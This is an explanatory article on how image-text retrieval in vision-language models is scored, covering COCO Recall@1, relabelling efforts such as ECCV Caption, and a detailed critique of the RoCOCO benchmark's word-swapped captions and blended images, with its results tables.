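# Do benchmarks built from misleading inputs reveal failures that standard accuracy hides in vision-language models?

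## How image-text retrieval is scored, and what the score misses

In image-text retrieval, a model must search a fixed set of candidates for the caption that describes a given image, or the image that a given caption describes. It is one of the most common tests for vision-language models, which process images and text together. Researchers compare models by how often they rank the right item first on a public test set. Some researchers have also deliberately added misleading candidates, such as a caption with one word changed so that it no longer fits its image, and accuracy has then dropped steeply. What such a drop shows about a model depends on what the ordinary score measures, and that score has sizeable errors of its own.

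### From pictures and sentences to a ranking

Large-scale image search commonly relies on a dual encoder, a model with one neural network for images and another for text. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. The image network turns a photograph into a vector, or list of numbers, and the text network turns a caption into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in one of the smaller CLIP models). Both networks train on a very large collection of captioned images, and each update to their weights moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. Vo (2026), in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, calls this contrastive pretraining and describes the result as a shared space where images and texts lie side by side.

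Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *TowerBridge*, write the computation compactly. An image $x$ passes through the image network $h_v$ and a final matrix $W_v$, which gives the vector $e_v = W_v h_v(x)$. A caption $y$ passes through the text network and a matrix of its own, which gives $e_t = W_t h_t(y)$. The match score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{e_v\cdot e_t}{\|e_v\|\,\|e_t\|}$$

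The numerator is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves only their direction. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The exact score matters little in practice, because images and captions occupy distinct regions of the shared space and even a perfect caption can lie some way from its photo. Retrieval uses only the order of the scores. The model computes the similarity between the query and every candidate, then sorts the candidates by score.

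Some models instead process an image and a caption together in one network, which can relate individual words to individual parts of the picture, and compute a score for each pair. Image-reading assistants, the generative models inside chat products that accept photographs, take an image and a question and write an answer, so they have no candidates to rank.

Search systems use dual encoders largely because they need far less computation than joint models. The standard test described below has 5,000 images and about 25,000 captions, which make about 125 million possible pairs. A joint model must process every pair. A dual encoder processes each item once, about 30,000 passes, and then compares the stored vectors with simple arithmetic. In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) timed both kinds on a single graphics processor: VinVL, a joint model, took 25 hours to rank the test set,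 and VSE++, a dual encoder, took one minute. The drawback of a dual encoder is that it gives a caption the same vector whichever image the caption is compared with.

### Recall@K and the COCO test

The usual score is Recall@K. For a set of queries $Q$,

$$\text{Recall@}K=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\text{hit}_K(q)$$

where $\text{hit}_K(q)$ is 1 if at least one item labelled correct for the query $q$ is among the $K$ highest-ranked candidates, and 0 otherwise. *CXR-Retrieve* (2026), a benchmark for searching chest X-rays, has the same definition and attributes it to standard practice in text-to-image retrieval. The name is a little unfortunate. Elsewhere in information retrieval, recall means the share of all relevant items that a search finds. Here one relevant item is enough, and the others could sit at rank 20,000 without changing the result. Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026), in *It Takes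 Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, call the same quantity Success@K, which is the better name, though Recall@K has stuck.

Most papers report retrieval scores on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by human annotators. The test split has 5,000 images with five captions each. When the query is an image, the pool, or gallery, is the full set of about 25,000 captions, five of which are labeled correct. When the query is a caption, the pool is the 5,000 images, only one of which is labeled correct. In either direction, a random guess at first place would be correct about once in 5,000 tries. This is the COCO 5K test. An easier variant, COCO 1K, splits the images into five groups of 1,000 and averages the results.

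To see how the scoring works, suppose the query is a photograph of a man on a beach with a red kite, and the pool holds only four captions. The similarity values in this example are invented.

| Caption in the pool | Similarity | Labelled correct for this photo |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody on the sand holding the string of a kite | 0.33 | no |
| A man flies a red kite at the beach | 0.31 | yes |
| A man walks his dog along the shore | 0.26 | no |
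| A plate of pasta with basil | 0.07 | no |

The labelled caption comes second, so this query adds 0 to Recall@1 and 1 to Recall@2. If three other image queries in the same test each had a labelled caption in first place, Recall@1 would be 75%. An annotator wrote the top-ranked caption for a different beach photo, but it is also true of this one, and a person searching for a caption would accept it. It still counts as an error because it is an unlabelled match, meaning that it fits the query but the dataset does not list the pair.

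Alomari and colleagues report that OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, with no further training on COCO, has a Recall@1 of 52.5% when the query is an image and 33.1% when it is a caption. Recall@10 is 84.7% for images and 69.0% for captions. So for about a third of the captions, the model ranks the labelled photo first out of 5,000, and for more than two thirds it ranks the photo in the top ten.

These percentages depend on the candidate pool as well as the model. BLIP, a model pre-trained on a large body of captioned images and then fine-tuned on COCO, reaches a Recall@1 of 86.1% on COCO 1K and 73.1% on COCO 5K in the comparison by Chun and colleagues, averaged over both retrieval directions. The same weights score lower on COCO 5K because its pool contains five times as many ordinary candidates that could rank first.

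### How many right answers COCO leaves out

Unlabelled matches exist because annotators wrote captions for one image at a time, and nobody compared those captions with the other 4,999 images. COCO has many pictures of tennis players, and "a man on a court swinging a tennis racket" is true of many of them.

Chun and colleagues looked for the missing pairs. Their dataset, Extended COCO Validation, keeps COCO's images and captions and adds labels. Paying people to inspect all 125 million pairs would have been too expensive, so they used models to select candidates and asked people to check them. They drew 1,261 image queries and 1,333 caption queries from the test split and kept the full pools of items to search. For every query, they took the five top-ranked items from each of five retrieval models. The models, which included CLIP, differed in design and training data, and one model's top-ranked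 item was usually outside the top three of the others. Together they therefore produced a wider range of candidates than five models that agreed would have.

Removing duplicates left 46,424 nominated pairs. On Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, 970 workers judged 43,200 pairs in batches of 20. To catch careless answers, each batch included one pair already known to match and one known not to. Workers could answer with a full yes, a partial yes, a mostly no or a full no. Either kind of yes counted as a match, and 21,995 pairs passed. Chun and colleagues then removed some faulty captions (several annotators had written things like "I am unable to see an image above") and merged in the labels from Crisscrossed Captions, an earlier and smaller effort of the same sort.

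In the resulting dataset, an image has 17.9 correct captions on average, where COCO lists five, and a caption has 8.5 correct images, where COCO lists one. About 97% of COCO's own labels passed the check, but they covered only 21% of the matching captions and 14% of the matching images that workers confirmed.

That count includes partial matches, though. For all five models, workers gave a full or partial yes to more than 80% of the first-ranked items, while the same models' Recall@1 on COCO is below 60%. If only a full yes counts, the share falls to between 48% and 54%, much nearer to the ordinary scores. In the sample question that workers saw, the caption describes one gray horse grazing, the photo shows two horses, one gray and one white, and the explanation calls the caption and photo "almost matched". That is reasonable for someone browsing photographs, but a benchmark that swaps a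 single word and counts the changed caption as wrong is designed to test this kind of small mismatch. Because corrected labels and misleading captions use different standards for a match, a model could look better under one and worse under the other without contradiction.

Candidate pooling leaves a match unlabelled if none of the five models ranked it in their top five, because human judges never saw it. Pooling also favours models that resemble those five, since the pool contains the kind of item they tend to retrieve. Chun and colleagues found that the ranking of models could shift considerably when a different model was the only source of candidates. Using several different models reduced the effect.

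### What happens to the ranking of models

With many correct items per query, a finer score becomes possible. Chun and colleagues recommend mAP@R, the mean average precision over the first $R$ ranks, where $R$ is the number of correct items for the query. For one query it is

$$\text{AP@}R=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}c_i\,P_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the item at rank $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and $P_i$ is the share of correct items among the first $i$. mAP@R is the average of the formula's value over all queries. When a query has only one correct item, as every caption query does under COCO's labels, the formula reduces to Recall@1.

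Take a caption with eight correct images. A model that gets first place right and the next seven wrong has an AP@R of 1/8, or 12.5%, and a perfect Recall@1. A model that gets first place wrong and the next seven right has an AP@R of 66.0% and a Recall@1 of zero. Most people would want the second list. Chun and colleagues collected 3,200 pairwise choices between result lists of this kind, and the preference scores they computed put the lists in the same order as mAP@R: 70.85 for the list with only its first item wrong and 13.15 for the list with only its first item right. (The raw votes printed in the appendix have yet another list winning, one with its first five items wrong. That looks like a mix-up of labels, but it makes the study weaker support than the scores alone suggest.)

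They then scored 25 published models both ways and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Tau between COCO 1K Recall@1 and ECCV mAP@R was 0.47. Twenty-five models make 300 pairs, so roughly 220 pairs are in the same order under both scores and roughly 80 are reversed. With COCO 5K in place of COCO 1K, tau was 0.39.

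Four of the 25 models show where the disagreements come from. VSE∞ and VSRN are earlier matching models trained for retrieval on COCO. CLIP is the large ViT-L/14 version, which was not trained for retrieval on COCO. All values are percentages, averaged over both retrieval directions.

| Model | COCO 5K Recall@1 | ECCV Recall@1 | ECCV mAP@R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 73.1 | 91.0 | 40.5 |
| VSE∞ (its strongest version) | 59.0 | 86.4 | 42.4 |
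| VSRN | 46.7 | 81.5 | 42.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.4 | 72.2 | 28.0 |

VSRN and CLIP score the same on COCO's own labels but differ by 14 points under mAP@R. VSRN also moves ahead of BLIP, which beat it by 26 points on COCO's labels. VSRN was one of the five models used to select candidates, which may have helped its score. However, a smaller CLIP was also one of the five, and its inclusion did not raise the CLIP family's scores.

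Both the labels and the formula changed between the first column and the last. Changing the labels alone reorders the models less. Recall@1 on the corrected labels still has a tau of 0.72 with COCO 1K Recall@1, and BLIP stays on top. Crisscrossed Captions, which added only about 40% more matches, did not change the order of the models on COCO 5K. Much of the reshuffling therefore comes from scoring the whole list of results instead of only the first. Recall@1 on better labels is good enough for someone who wants one good photo, but someone who wants to see all the tennis players has reason to distrust the usual leaderboard.

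### Checking the failures by hand

A later audit started with the errors. In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024) trained a dual encoder at Google DeepMind on a billion images with long machine-written captions. It did very well on tests of fine detail, but they were disappointed by its Recall@1 of 56.3% for finding COCO images from captions. They had three people judge each of 500 randomly chosen failures. By majority vote, the image the model returned was an appropriate match for the caption in 70.2% of these cases.

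The model failed on 43.7% of captions. If seven tenths of those failures returned acceptable images, the labels account for about 31 points of the shortfall, and the share of captions with an acceptable first result is closer to 87% than 56%. However, the raters did not have to say whether the returned image was as good as the labelled one, and a caption like "a cheese pizza on a plate on a table" is easy to match. The audit also covers only one model and only the retrieval of images from captions. In the other direction, Stone and colleagues noticed that a notable fraction of the failures involved captions that were wrong for their own photo, so the pool might contain no right answer.

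The same model reached 94.5% on DOCCI, another 5,000-image test, where the descriptions average 136 words and rarely fit a second photo. An openly available CLIP also improved, from 37.8% to 58.4%, but by less, so part of the first model's gain must come from its training on long captions. SVO-Probes, a dataset of images paired with short sentences, is a more extreme case than COCO. Beňová and colleagues found that human judges considered the first-ranked item correct for 54% to 90% of queries, depending on the model, while it was correct under the dataset's labels for only 6% to 21%.

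In 2026, papers usually still report the standard COCO score, and careful ones repeat the result on the corrected labels. Alomari and colleagues did so for a method that slightly alters the weights of an existing dual encoder. Across 21 versions of CLIP, their edit raised COCO Recall@1 by an average of 3.8 points for image queries and 2.8 points for caption queries. On the ECCV Caption labels, Recall@1 rose by 3.3 points in both directions, and mAP@R rose from 27.3% to 29.0% for image queries and from 38.1% to 40.7% for caption queries. All 21 models improved on every measure, so the gain does not depend on which captions COCO lists. Absolute scores still vary with the choice of labels. The unedited models averaged 79.7% Recall@1 for caption queries on the corrected labels, whereas the three whose full COCO scores the paper prints lie between 33% and 49%.

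Corrected labels can expose a misjudged ranking, but they cover fewer queries, so they are of little help in separating two models that are a point apart. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026), which proposes another way of improving retrieval, repeats its tests with both Crisscrossed Captions and ECCV Caption. Only 643 of the ECCV caption queries fall inside the half of the COCO test images that the paper uses. One component of the method improved results on caption queries by 0.31 to 1.71 points, but with so few queries, none of those differences was statistically significant.

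By the DeepMind audit's count, three in ten of the failures were genuine. Alomari and colleagues found that 41% of the missed caption queries for one CLIP model returned "hub" images, photographs that rank first for many captions they do not match. This is a systematic fault, and it can be detected on the ordinary test by checking which images rank first.

### Three claims that a falling score can support

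Unlabelled matches make the clean score, the one on the unmodified test set, too low, but the composition of the image pool can make it too high. When the query is a caption, nearly all of the 5,000 COCO images are nothing like it and are easy to reject, as a plate of pasta is for a query about kites. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026), which tests queries that contain a negation (such as a cat but no dog), reports that under 1% of the images in a standard 5,000-image pool are confusing for each query. Ignoring the difference between a red kite and a red umbrella might therefore almost never change a model's result.

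Misleading candidates are meant to fill this gap. *RoCOCO* (Park, Um and colleagues, 2023) added captions with one word changed, and images mixed with unrelated ones, to the COCO test pool. In its most quoted result, BLIP's Recall@1 for image queries fell from 81.9% to 48.4%. Readers can draw three different claims from a drop like this, and each needs its own evidence.

Adding misleading items to the pool can only lower Recall@1 or leave it unchanged. As long as the added items are labeled wrong, they can push a correct item out of first place but never put one there. Ordinary photographs and captions have the same effect, as BLIP's 13-point drop from COCO 1K to COCO 5K shows. Only the size of the drop is informative, and only when compared with the drop that other added items would cause.

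A stronger claim is that the drop in score exposes a defect that the clean score hid. Unlabelled matches that were in the pool from the start cannot cause the drop, because a query that already lost to one of them still loses after the pool grows. But an altered caption that is still true of its photo can cause it, and so can a scoring rule that treats a near-tie as a complete failure. Supporting the claim therefore requires showing that the winning items are wrong, that the cause lies in the model rather than in how the test was built, and that the clean score gave no warning. On the last point, a stress test that ranked models in the same order as the clean test would reveal less than one that reordered them. Park and colleagues cite the relabelled versions of COCO but set them aside because they wanted to probe models' weaknesses rather than build a better dataset. Sanghyuk Chun, who led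 the work on ECCV Caption, is a co-author of both papers.

The most consequential claim is that the defect matters in systems people use. Park and colleagues ask in their introduction how robust the models are "when used in the wild", and they say that automatic ratings of generated images could lose credibility and robots could carry out the wrong instruction. These possibilities are reasons for running the test, but the test doesn't measure them. Its recall figures come from COCO photographs and captions that the researchers altered. Applying those figures to a search engine or a robot would also require knowing how often comparable near-misses appear in real retrieval pools and what the rest of the system does when the first result is wrong.

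## How RoCOCO builds its misleading captions and images

RoCOCO, short for Robustness Benchmark of MS-COCO, keeps the queries of the COCO 5K test but doubles the pool of captions or images that a model searches. For image queries, Park and colleagues add 25,000 altered captions to the 25,000 originals, one made from each. They made four such sets of altered captions, and each test uses one. For caption queries, they add 5,000 altered images to the 5,000 originals. Altered items are never used as queries or counted as correct answers.

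RoCOCO's design has two competing aims. A person should notice the alteration at once, but the model's vector for the altered caption or image should stay close to its vector for the original. Park and colleagues posted the benchmark in 2023 and presented a revised version, with some different scores, at a European Conference on Computer Vision workshop in 2024.

### Choosing the word to replace

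To make a misleading caption, Park and colleagues replace one noun, and they pick the noun that contributes least to the caption's vector. They measure this with an embedding-influence score. Let $f_T(C)$ be the vector that a text network produces for the caption $C$, and let $C\setminus c_s$ be the same caption without the word $c_s$. The score is

$$EI(c_s)=1-\frac{f_T(C)\cdot f_T(C\setminus c_s)}{\|f_T(C)\|\,\|f_T(C\setminus c_s)\|}$$

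The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. If removing the word leaves the vector's direction unchanged, the similarity is 1 and the score is 0. A dual encoder ranks captions by their vectors alone, so a caption whose vector has hardly changed should match the photo about as well as the original did. In one of the paper's examples, "tram" has a large influence on the vector and "umbrella" has a small one, although both matter to the meaning.

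In an invented example, VSRN turns the caption "A woman holding her umbrella waits beside a tram" into the vector (3, 4). Removing "umbrella" changes the vector to (8, 15). The dot product of the two vectors is 84 and their lengths are 5 and 17, so their cosine similarity is 84/85, or 0.988, and the score is 1 − 0.988 = 0.012. Removing "woman" instead gives (5, 12) and a score of 0.031, and removing "tram" gives (4, 3) and a score of 0.040. CLIP, VSE∞ and BLIP go through the same steps, and their scores in the table are also invented.

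| Noun removed | VSRN | CLIP | VSE∞ | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.040 |
| umbrella | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| tram | 0.040 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.070 |

Each model votes for the noun it scores lowest. Here "umbrella" gets three votes and "woman" one, so RoCOCO replaces "umbrella" with a word such as "gun". If several words tie, Park and colleagues choose one at random.

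The score depends only on the text and measures the effect of removing a word, but the altered caption replaces that word with a new one. Replacing "umbrella" with "gun" might move the vector much further than removing "umbrella" did. A low score can also mean either that the network underweights the word or that the word adds little information. For example, removing "surfboard" from "a surfer riding a wave on a surfboard" may change the vector little because the other words already imply a surfboard.

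It does predict which changes cause errors. Park and colleagues tested this by deleting nouns without replacing them and adding the shortened captions to the pool. In the 2023 version, BLIP's Recall@1 for image queries fell from 81.9% to 72.7% when they deleted the noun with the highest score, to 65.5% when they deleted a random noun, and to 59.3% when they deleted the noun with the lowest score. Seven of the eight models in this test showed the same order. (For VSRN, deleting the highest-scoring noun did slightly more damage than deleting a random one.)

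Deleting a noun usually doesn't make a caption false, though. "A woman holding her waits beside a tram" is ungrammatical, but nothing in it contradicts the photo. The test still counts such captions as wrong answers, and models often choose them. So a model can be marked wrong for choosing a caption that contains no false word and only lacks a low-influence noun.

Park and colleagues also report that at least two of the four models picked the same word in over 70% of captions, which they take as a sign of a weakness common to different architectures. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If four models choose among three nouns, at least two must pick the same one. With six nouns, random picks would include a match 72% of the time. If the models chose among all the words of a ten-word caption, that figure would be about 50%. In the remaining captions, each model picked a different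 word, and the tie rule selected one at random.

### Four sources of new words

To choose replacement words, Park and colleagues sort words into concept groups. They take 24 groups, such as food, people and places, from GRIT, an earlier benchmark of vision tasks that classified the nouns in COCO and other datasets. They add seven of their own: materials, colours, directions, vehicle parts, shapes, events and numbers. The table applies each of the four replacement rules to the invented caption. "Rope", "pizza" and "gun" are the paper's substitutes for "umbrella", and "viscount" appears in some of its other random-word captions.

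| Caption set | Where the new word comes from | Altered caption |
|---|---|---|
| Same-concept | The same group as the old word (here, tools) | A woman holding her rope waits beside a tram |
| Diff-concept | A different group, chosen at random | A woman holding her pizza waits beside a tram |
| Rand-voca | The vocabulary of BERT, a language model, limited to words in English letters | A woman holding her viscount waits beside a tram |
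| Danger | A list of words about public security | A woman holding her gun waits beside a tram |

The Same-concept and Diff-concept words already occur in the datasets, so only their combination with the rest of the caption is new. Rand-voca often inserts words that people rarely use to describe a photograph. Danger is narrower and tests whether models can tell a threatening scene from a harmless one.

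Park and colleagues found the nouns with spaCy, a program that tags each word with its part of speech, and they admit that it sometimes mistagged other words as nouns. Several of the added groups contain adjectives and numerals anyway, so the Same-concept examples include a dog that changes from "brown" to "green". In another example, a bicycle's "wheel" becomes its "timer", an odd choice from a group of vehicle parts.

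A separate experiment replaces two to five words in a caption, not only nouns, with random words from BERT's vocabulary. One resulting caption is "three men in baseball uniforms simplicity fighting yourselves hospitals crowd shuttle them". These captions are not part of the four main sets.

### Blended and patched photographs

The altered images each combine an original photograph $x^o$ with a second photograph $x^f$, which Park and colleagues draw at random from the COCO test set. There are two ways of combining them:

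$$\text{Mix: }\ \tilde{x}=\lambda x^{o}+(1-\lambda)\,x^{f}$$

$$\text{Patch: }\ \tilde{x}=M\odot x^{o}+(1-M)\odot x^{f}$$

Mix blends the two pictures over their whole area, and the mixing ratio $\lambda$ is the weight of the original. Patch pastes a piece of the second picture over the original. $M$ is a grid of ones and zeros the size of the image, and $\odot$ means multiplication position by position, so the result has the original's pixels where $M$ is 1 and the second picture's pixels where $M$ is 0. For Patch, $\lambda$ is the share of ones in $M$. The techniques come from Mixup and CutMix, two existing methods of combining images.

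At a ratio of 0.9, a Mix image looks like the original with the second picture faintly visible over it. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the original and 50 in the second picture, on a 0–255 scale, has a brightness of 185 in the blend. In a Patch image at the same ratio, the patch covers a tenth of the area. If it has the same proportions as the photo, it spans about 32% of each side, so on a 640 by 480 photo it measures about 202 by 152 pixels, which is large enough to hide a face. At 0.8, the patch spans about 45% of each side, and the second picture in a Mix image is easy to make out. One of the paper's examples at this ratio has a visible aeroplane in a scene where it doesn't belong.

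The main tests use ratios of 0.9 and 0.8, and an appendix adds 0.7 and 0.6. Park and colleagues generated the images three times for each ratio, with different random choices, and averaged the scores.

Park and colleagues used no model to choose the second photo or the location of the patch, so the image sets do not target weak spots as the captions do. They examined the influence of image regions only afterwards, by dividing a photo into 16 parts, blanking out each part in turn and comparing the resulting vector with the original. In their examples of altered images that ranked first, the patch covered something important to a human viewer, such as a kite or a man's face, but left the regions with the most influence on the vector visible.

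### Are the altered items really wrong?

The scores are meaningful only if the added items are wrong answers. In a datasheet that accompanied the 2023 version, Park and colleagues assert that each altered caption "is related to the corresponding image but does not match the image". Neither the paper nor the datasheet reports that anyone compared the captions with the photographs. The datasheet says that no crowdworkers took part in collecting the data. It promises a review of the text before publication, but the stated purpose was to catch words that spaCy had wrongly tagged as nouns. That review wouldn't establish that replacing "umbrella" with "rope" makes a caption false. By contrast, people checked the pairs that Chun and colleagues added to COCO's labels.

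Some of the printed captions are clearly false of their photos, such as one that calls a brown dog green. Others may still be true. One Same-concept pair changes "A table set for a traditional Thanksgiving dinner" to a traditional Christmas dinner, and many photos would fit both captions unless a pumpkin or a Christmas tree were in view. Another pair changes "square" dishes to "round" ones, but a laid table can easily hold both shapes. The rule, as Park and colleagues describe it, also doesn't exclude a broader term from the same group, so "man" could become "person" and leave the caption true.

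The Danger captions have a different problem. In one example from the datasheet, "criminal" replaces "man", but a photograph of a man on a bench can't show that he has no criminal record. A good system should avoid the caption because its claim is unsupported, but a model that ranks it highly has not necessarily misread the picture.

An altered caption can also correctly describe a different photo in the test set. The pool for every image query includes all 25,000 altered captions. If "a man riding a horse" became "a man riding an elephant", the new caption would be correct for any of the 5,000 test photos that showed a man riding an elephant, but the benchmark would count retrieving it for that photo as an error. COCO's original captions already have many unlabelled matches of this kind, and the altered captions can add to them.

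Even a small share of true captions among the altered ones could matter, because a competent model will tend to rank them above the false ones. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of the altered captions still fit their photos, and that each of these has a 50% chance of ranking first, compared with 15% for a false one. Then about 15% of the altered captions that ranked first would be true, three times their share of the set. To find the real numbers, someone would have to check a few hundred of the altered captions that ranked first by hand, as Stone and colleagues did with their model's failures on ordinary COCO.

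True captions probably don't explain most of the errors, however. True captions should be most common in Same-concept and rarest in Rand-voca, since a random word such as "viscount" almost never fits. Yet in the 2023 results, 13 of the 14 models lost more accuracy on Rand-voca than on Same-concept. Rand-voca captions are almost certainly wrong, but as a test they have the weakness that they often read like nothing a person would write, whereas Same-concept captions read naturally.

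The assumption is much weaker for images. A photo of a man flying a red kite at the beach still shows that scene when a pasta dish is blended in at 10%, and the caption doesn't describe everything else in the frame. Park and colleagues argue that people would not prefer the mixed image to the original. That is surely right, but it concerns which picture is better, not which one the caption describes. A model that ranks the blended image first has failed to favor the clean photograph, but it may still have interpreted the caption correctly.

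A Patch image can be a real mismatch if the patch covers the kite, but at a ratio of 0.9 the patch will often land on sand or sky instead. The results also fit the view that many altered images remain acceptable answers. With Mix, BLIP lost 37% of its Recall@1 at a ratio of 0.9, where the altered image was closest to the original, and only 10% at 0.6. The wrong answers in this part of RoCOCO are wrong mainly because the benchmark labels them that way, so the image test is better evidence about sensitivity to contamination than about the understanding of captions. Someone who runs a search service may well want that sensitivity.

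### Unnatural captions and the models that voted

Park and colleagues concede that random replacement produces some unnatural sentences, such as "A war on bicycle riding next to a train", where "war" has replaced "man". They argue that these sentences still work because a model that understands the words and the picture should reject them. This is a fair defense of the sentences as a test of understanding, but they are still unlikely to appear in a real collection of captions.

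The vote that selects which words to replace could also skew the comparison between models. It uses VSRN, CLIP, VSE∞ and BLIP, which are among the 14 models that the benchmark ranks. As with ECCV Caption, the choice of models used for selection can favour some models over others. In RoCOCO, it probably makes the test harder for these four models, because the words replaced are the ones they weight least. In the 2023 results, however, all 14 models, including the ten not used in the vote, lost accuracy on every caption set.

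Seven of those ten are other sizes or training versions of CLIP, BLIP and VSE∞, which were used in the vote. Only ALBEF, SAF and SGR come from outside the four model families used in the vote. In the 2023 version, they lost 22%, 29% and 27% of their Recall@1 on Rand-voca, while VSRN, which was used in the vote, lost 20%. Being left out of the vote did not protect these models, though three is a small sample. The deletion test also suggests that the vote is not the main cause of the errors. Deleting a random noun, which requires no vote, caused a drop for BLIP that was 72% as large as the drop from deleting the lowest-scoring noun.

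## How far scores fall, and what counts as a failure

The 14 models lost between 8% and 51% of their clean Recall@1 on image queries, and between 9% and 39% on caption queries at the two main mixing ratios. To judge whether a loss of 40% is bad, we can compare it with the loss for a model that can't tell an altered item from its original at all, which we can work out from the design of the test.

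### Results for image queries

Besides the new Recall@1, Park and colleagues report two other measures. The drop rate is the loss as a share of the clean score, and the Recall Score of Manipulated Samples (RSMS) is the share of queries for which an altered item ranks first. On Rand-voca, BLIP ViT-B's Recall@1 fell from 81.9% to 48.4%, a loss of 33.5 points and a drop rate of 41% (33.5/81.9). Its RSMS was 44%.

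The table gives the 2024 results in percent. "Zero-shot" means the model had no further training on COCO. ViT-B and ViT-L are smaller and larger image networks. ALBEF, like CLIP and BLIP, was trained on a large collection of captioned images. The last six rows are earlier matching models, including three versions of VSE∞ that start from different image features.

| Model | Clean Recall@1 | Rand-voca Recall@1 | Rand-voca drop rate | Rand-voca RSMS | Same-concept Recall@1 | Danger Recall@1 |
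|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot | 50.1 | 36.9 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | 52.4 | 40.2 | 23.4 | 31.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 56.0 | 41.4 | 26.1 | 31.7 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| ALBEF | 77.6 | 59.4 | 23.5 | 26.8 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| BLIP ViT-B, zero-shot | 70.5 | 34.8 | 50.6 | 55.6 | 48.5 | 42.4 |
| BLIP ViT-B | 81.9 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 44.1 | 59.3 | 67.8 |
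| BLIP ViT-L, zero-shot | 73.7 | 47.3 | 35.7 | 38.6 | 57.0 | 55.9 |
| BLIP ViT-L | 82.4 | 64.6 | 21.6 | 24.0 | 70.5 | 72.4 |
| VSRN | 52.7 | 45.0 | 14.6 | 16.3 | 47.4 | 46.8 |
| SAF | 55.5 | 41.3 | 25.5 | 28.5 | 44.7 | 42.8 |
| SGR | 57.2 | 43.7 | 23.7 | 26.9 | 45.7 | 44.9 |
| VSE∞ (region) | 58.0 | 32.7 | 43.6 | 46.8 | 41.8 | 37.7 |
| VSE∞ (grid) | 59.4 | 31.8 | 46.5 | 48.9 | 42.4 | 39.7 |
| VSE∞ (WSL grid) | 66.1 | 37.6 | 43.1 | 46.1 | 50.0 | 45.4 |

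Rand-voca, which uses random dictionary words, caused the largest drop for 12 of the 14 models. The exceptions were the two smaller CLIP models, which lost slightly more on Same-concept. Danger caused the smallest drop for six models, including BLIP ViT-B, but the zero-shot version of BLIP ViT-B lost 40% of its Recall@1 on it.

RSMS counts every query for which an altered caption ranks first, including those the model had already failed on the clean test, so it can overstate how many queries the altered captions spoiled. Recall@1 falls only when an altered caption displaces a correct one from first place, so the drop in Recall@1 equals the share of new errors, and the rest of RSMS comes from old ones. BLIP ViT-B's RSMS of 44.1% consists of 33.5 points of new errors and 10.6 points of old ones. For CLIP ViT-B/32, about 13 points are new errors and 20 are old ones, so in about three fifths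 of the cases where an altered caption ranked first, it replaced a caption that was already wrong.

Two of the printed RSMS values look like mistakes. CLIP ViT-L/14 has 30.2% on Danger, while the other two CLIP models, with similar drop rates, have 18% and 20%. On one set of patched images, BLIP ViT-B has 42.6%, while BLIP ViT-L, with nearly the same drop rate, has 29.2%. The Recall@1 figures in both cases are in line with the rest, so they are safer to use.

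### The score of a model that ignores the change

Each original caption has exactly one altered twin in the pool. Suppose that a model gives both captions the same similarity to every photo, so that chance decides which of them ranks higher. Whichever caption came first on the clean test now ties with its twin and keeps first place half the time. If the clean Recall@1 is $R$, then

$$\text{new Recall@1}=\frac{R}{2},\qquad \text{drop rate}=\frac{R-R/2}{R}=\frac{1}{2},\qquad \text{RSMS}=\frac{R}{2}+\frac{1-R}{2}=\frac{1}{2}$$

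In the last formula, the first term comes from queries the model used to get right and the second from queries it used to get wrong. Since $R$ cancels, 50% is the reference point for both weak and strong models. The same reasoning applies to caption queries, because each original image also has one altered copy.

A model that ignores the changed word would lose about 50% of its Recall@1, and some models did little or no better on Rand-voca. Zero-shot BLIP ViT-B had a drop rate of 50.6% and an RSMS of 55.6%, and the three versions of VSE∞ did only slightly better. Most of the others lost about a quarter of their Recall@1, and VSRN lost 15%. On Same-concept, where the new words are ordinary ones, no model came close to losing 50%. Zero-shot BLIP ViT-B again did worst, losing 31%.

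A score of 50% doesn't prove that a model is blind, though a blind model must score 50%. A COCO photo has five correct captions and therefore five altered twins, any of which can rank first. In an invented example, the five originals all have a similarity of 0.30 to the photo, and each twin independently has a similarity of 0.29 four times out of five and 0.31 once in five. The model ranks any given original above its own twin 80% of the time, so it is far from blind. But all five twins stay below 0.30 only 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time, so the model loses 67% of its Recall@1. Counting how often each caption outranks its own twin would distinguish a blind model from one like this, but Park and colleagues don't report that count.

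Doubling the pool may lower a model's accuracy whatever the new captions contain, so a drop of zero is not quite the right reference point either. When Park and colleagues added captions with five words replaced at random, BLIP ViT-B lost 1.4 points of Recall@1, compared with 33.5 points on Rand-voca. The number of added captions therefore explains very little of its loss on Rand-voca, and nearly all of it depends on how closely the captions resemble the originals.

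### Results for caption queries

For BLIP ViT-B, whose clean Recall@1 on caption queries is 64.3%, the image sets gave the following results.

| Weight of the original photo | Mix Recall@1 | Mix drop rate | Patch Recall@1 | Patch drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40.7 | 36.7 | 48.4 | 24.7 |
| 0.8 | 47.0 | 27.0 | 52.6 | 18.2 |
| 0.7 | 53.6 | 16.7 | 55.2 | 14.2 |
| 0.6 | 57.8 | 10.2 | 56.7 | 11.9 |

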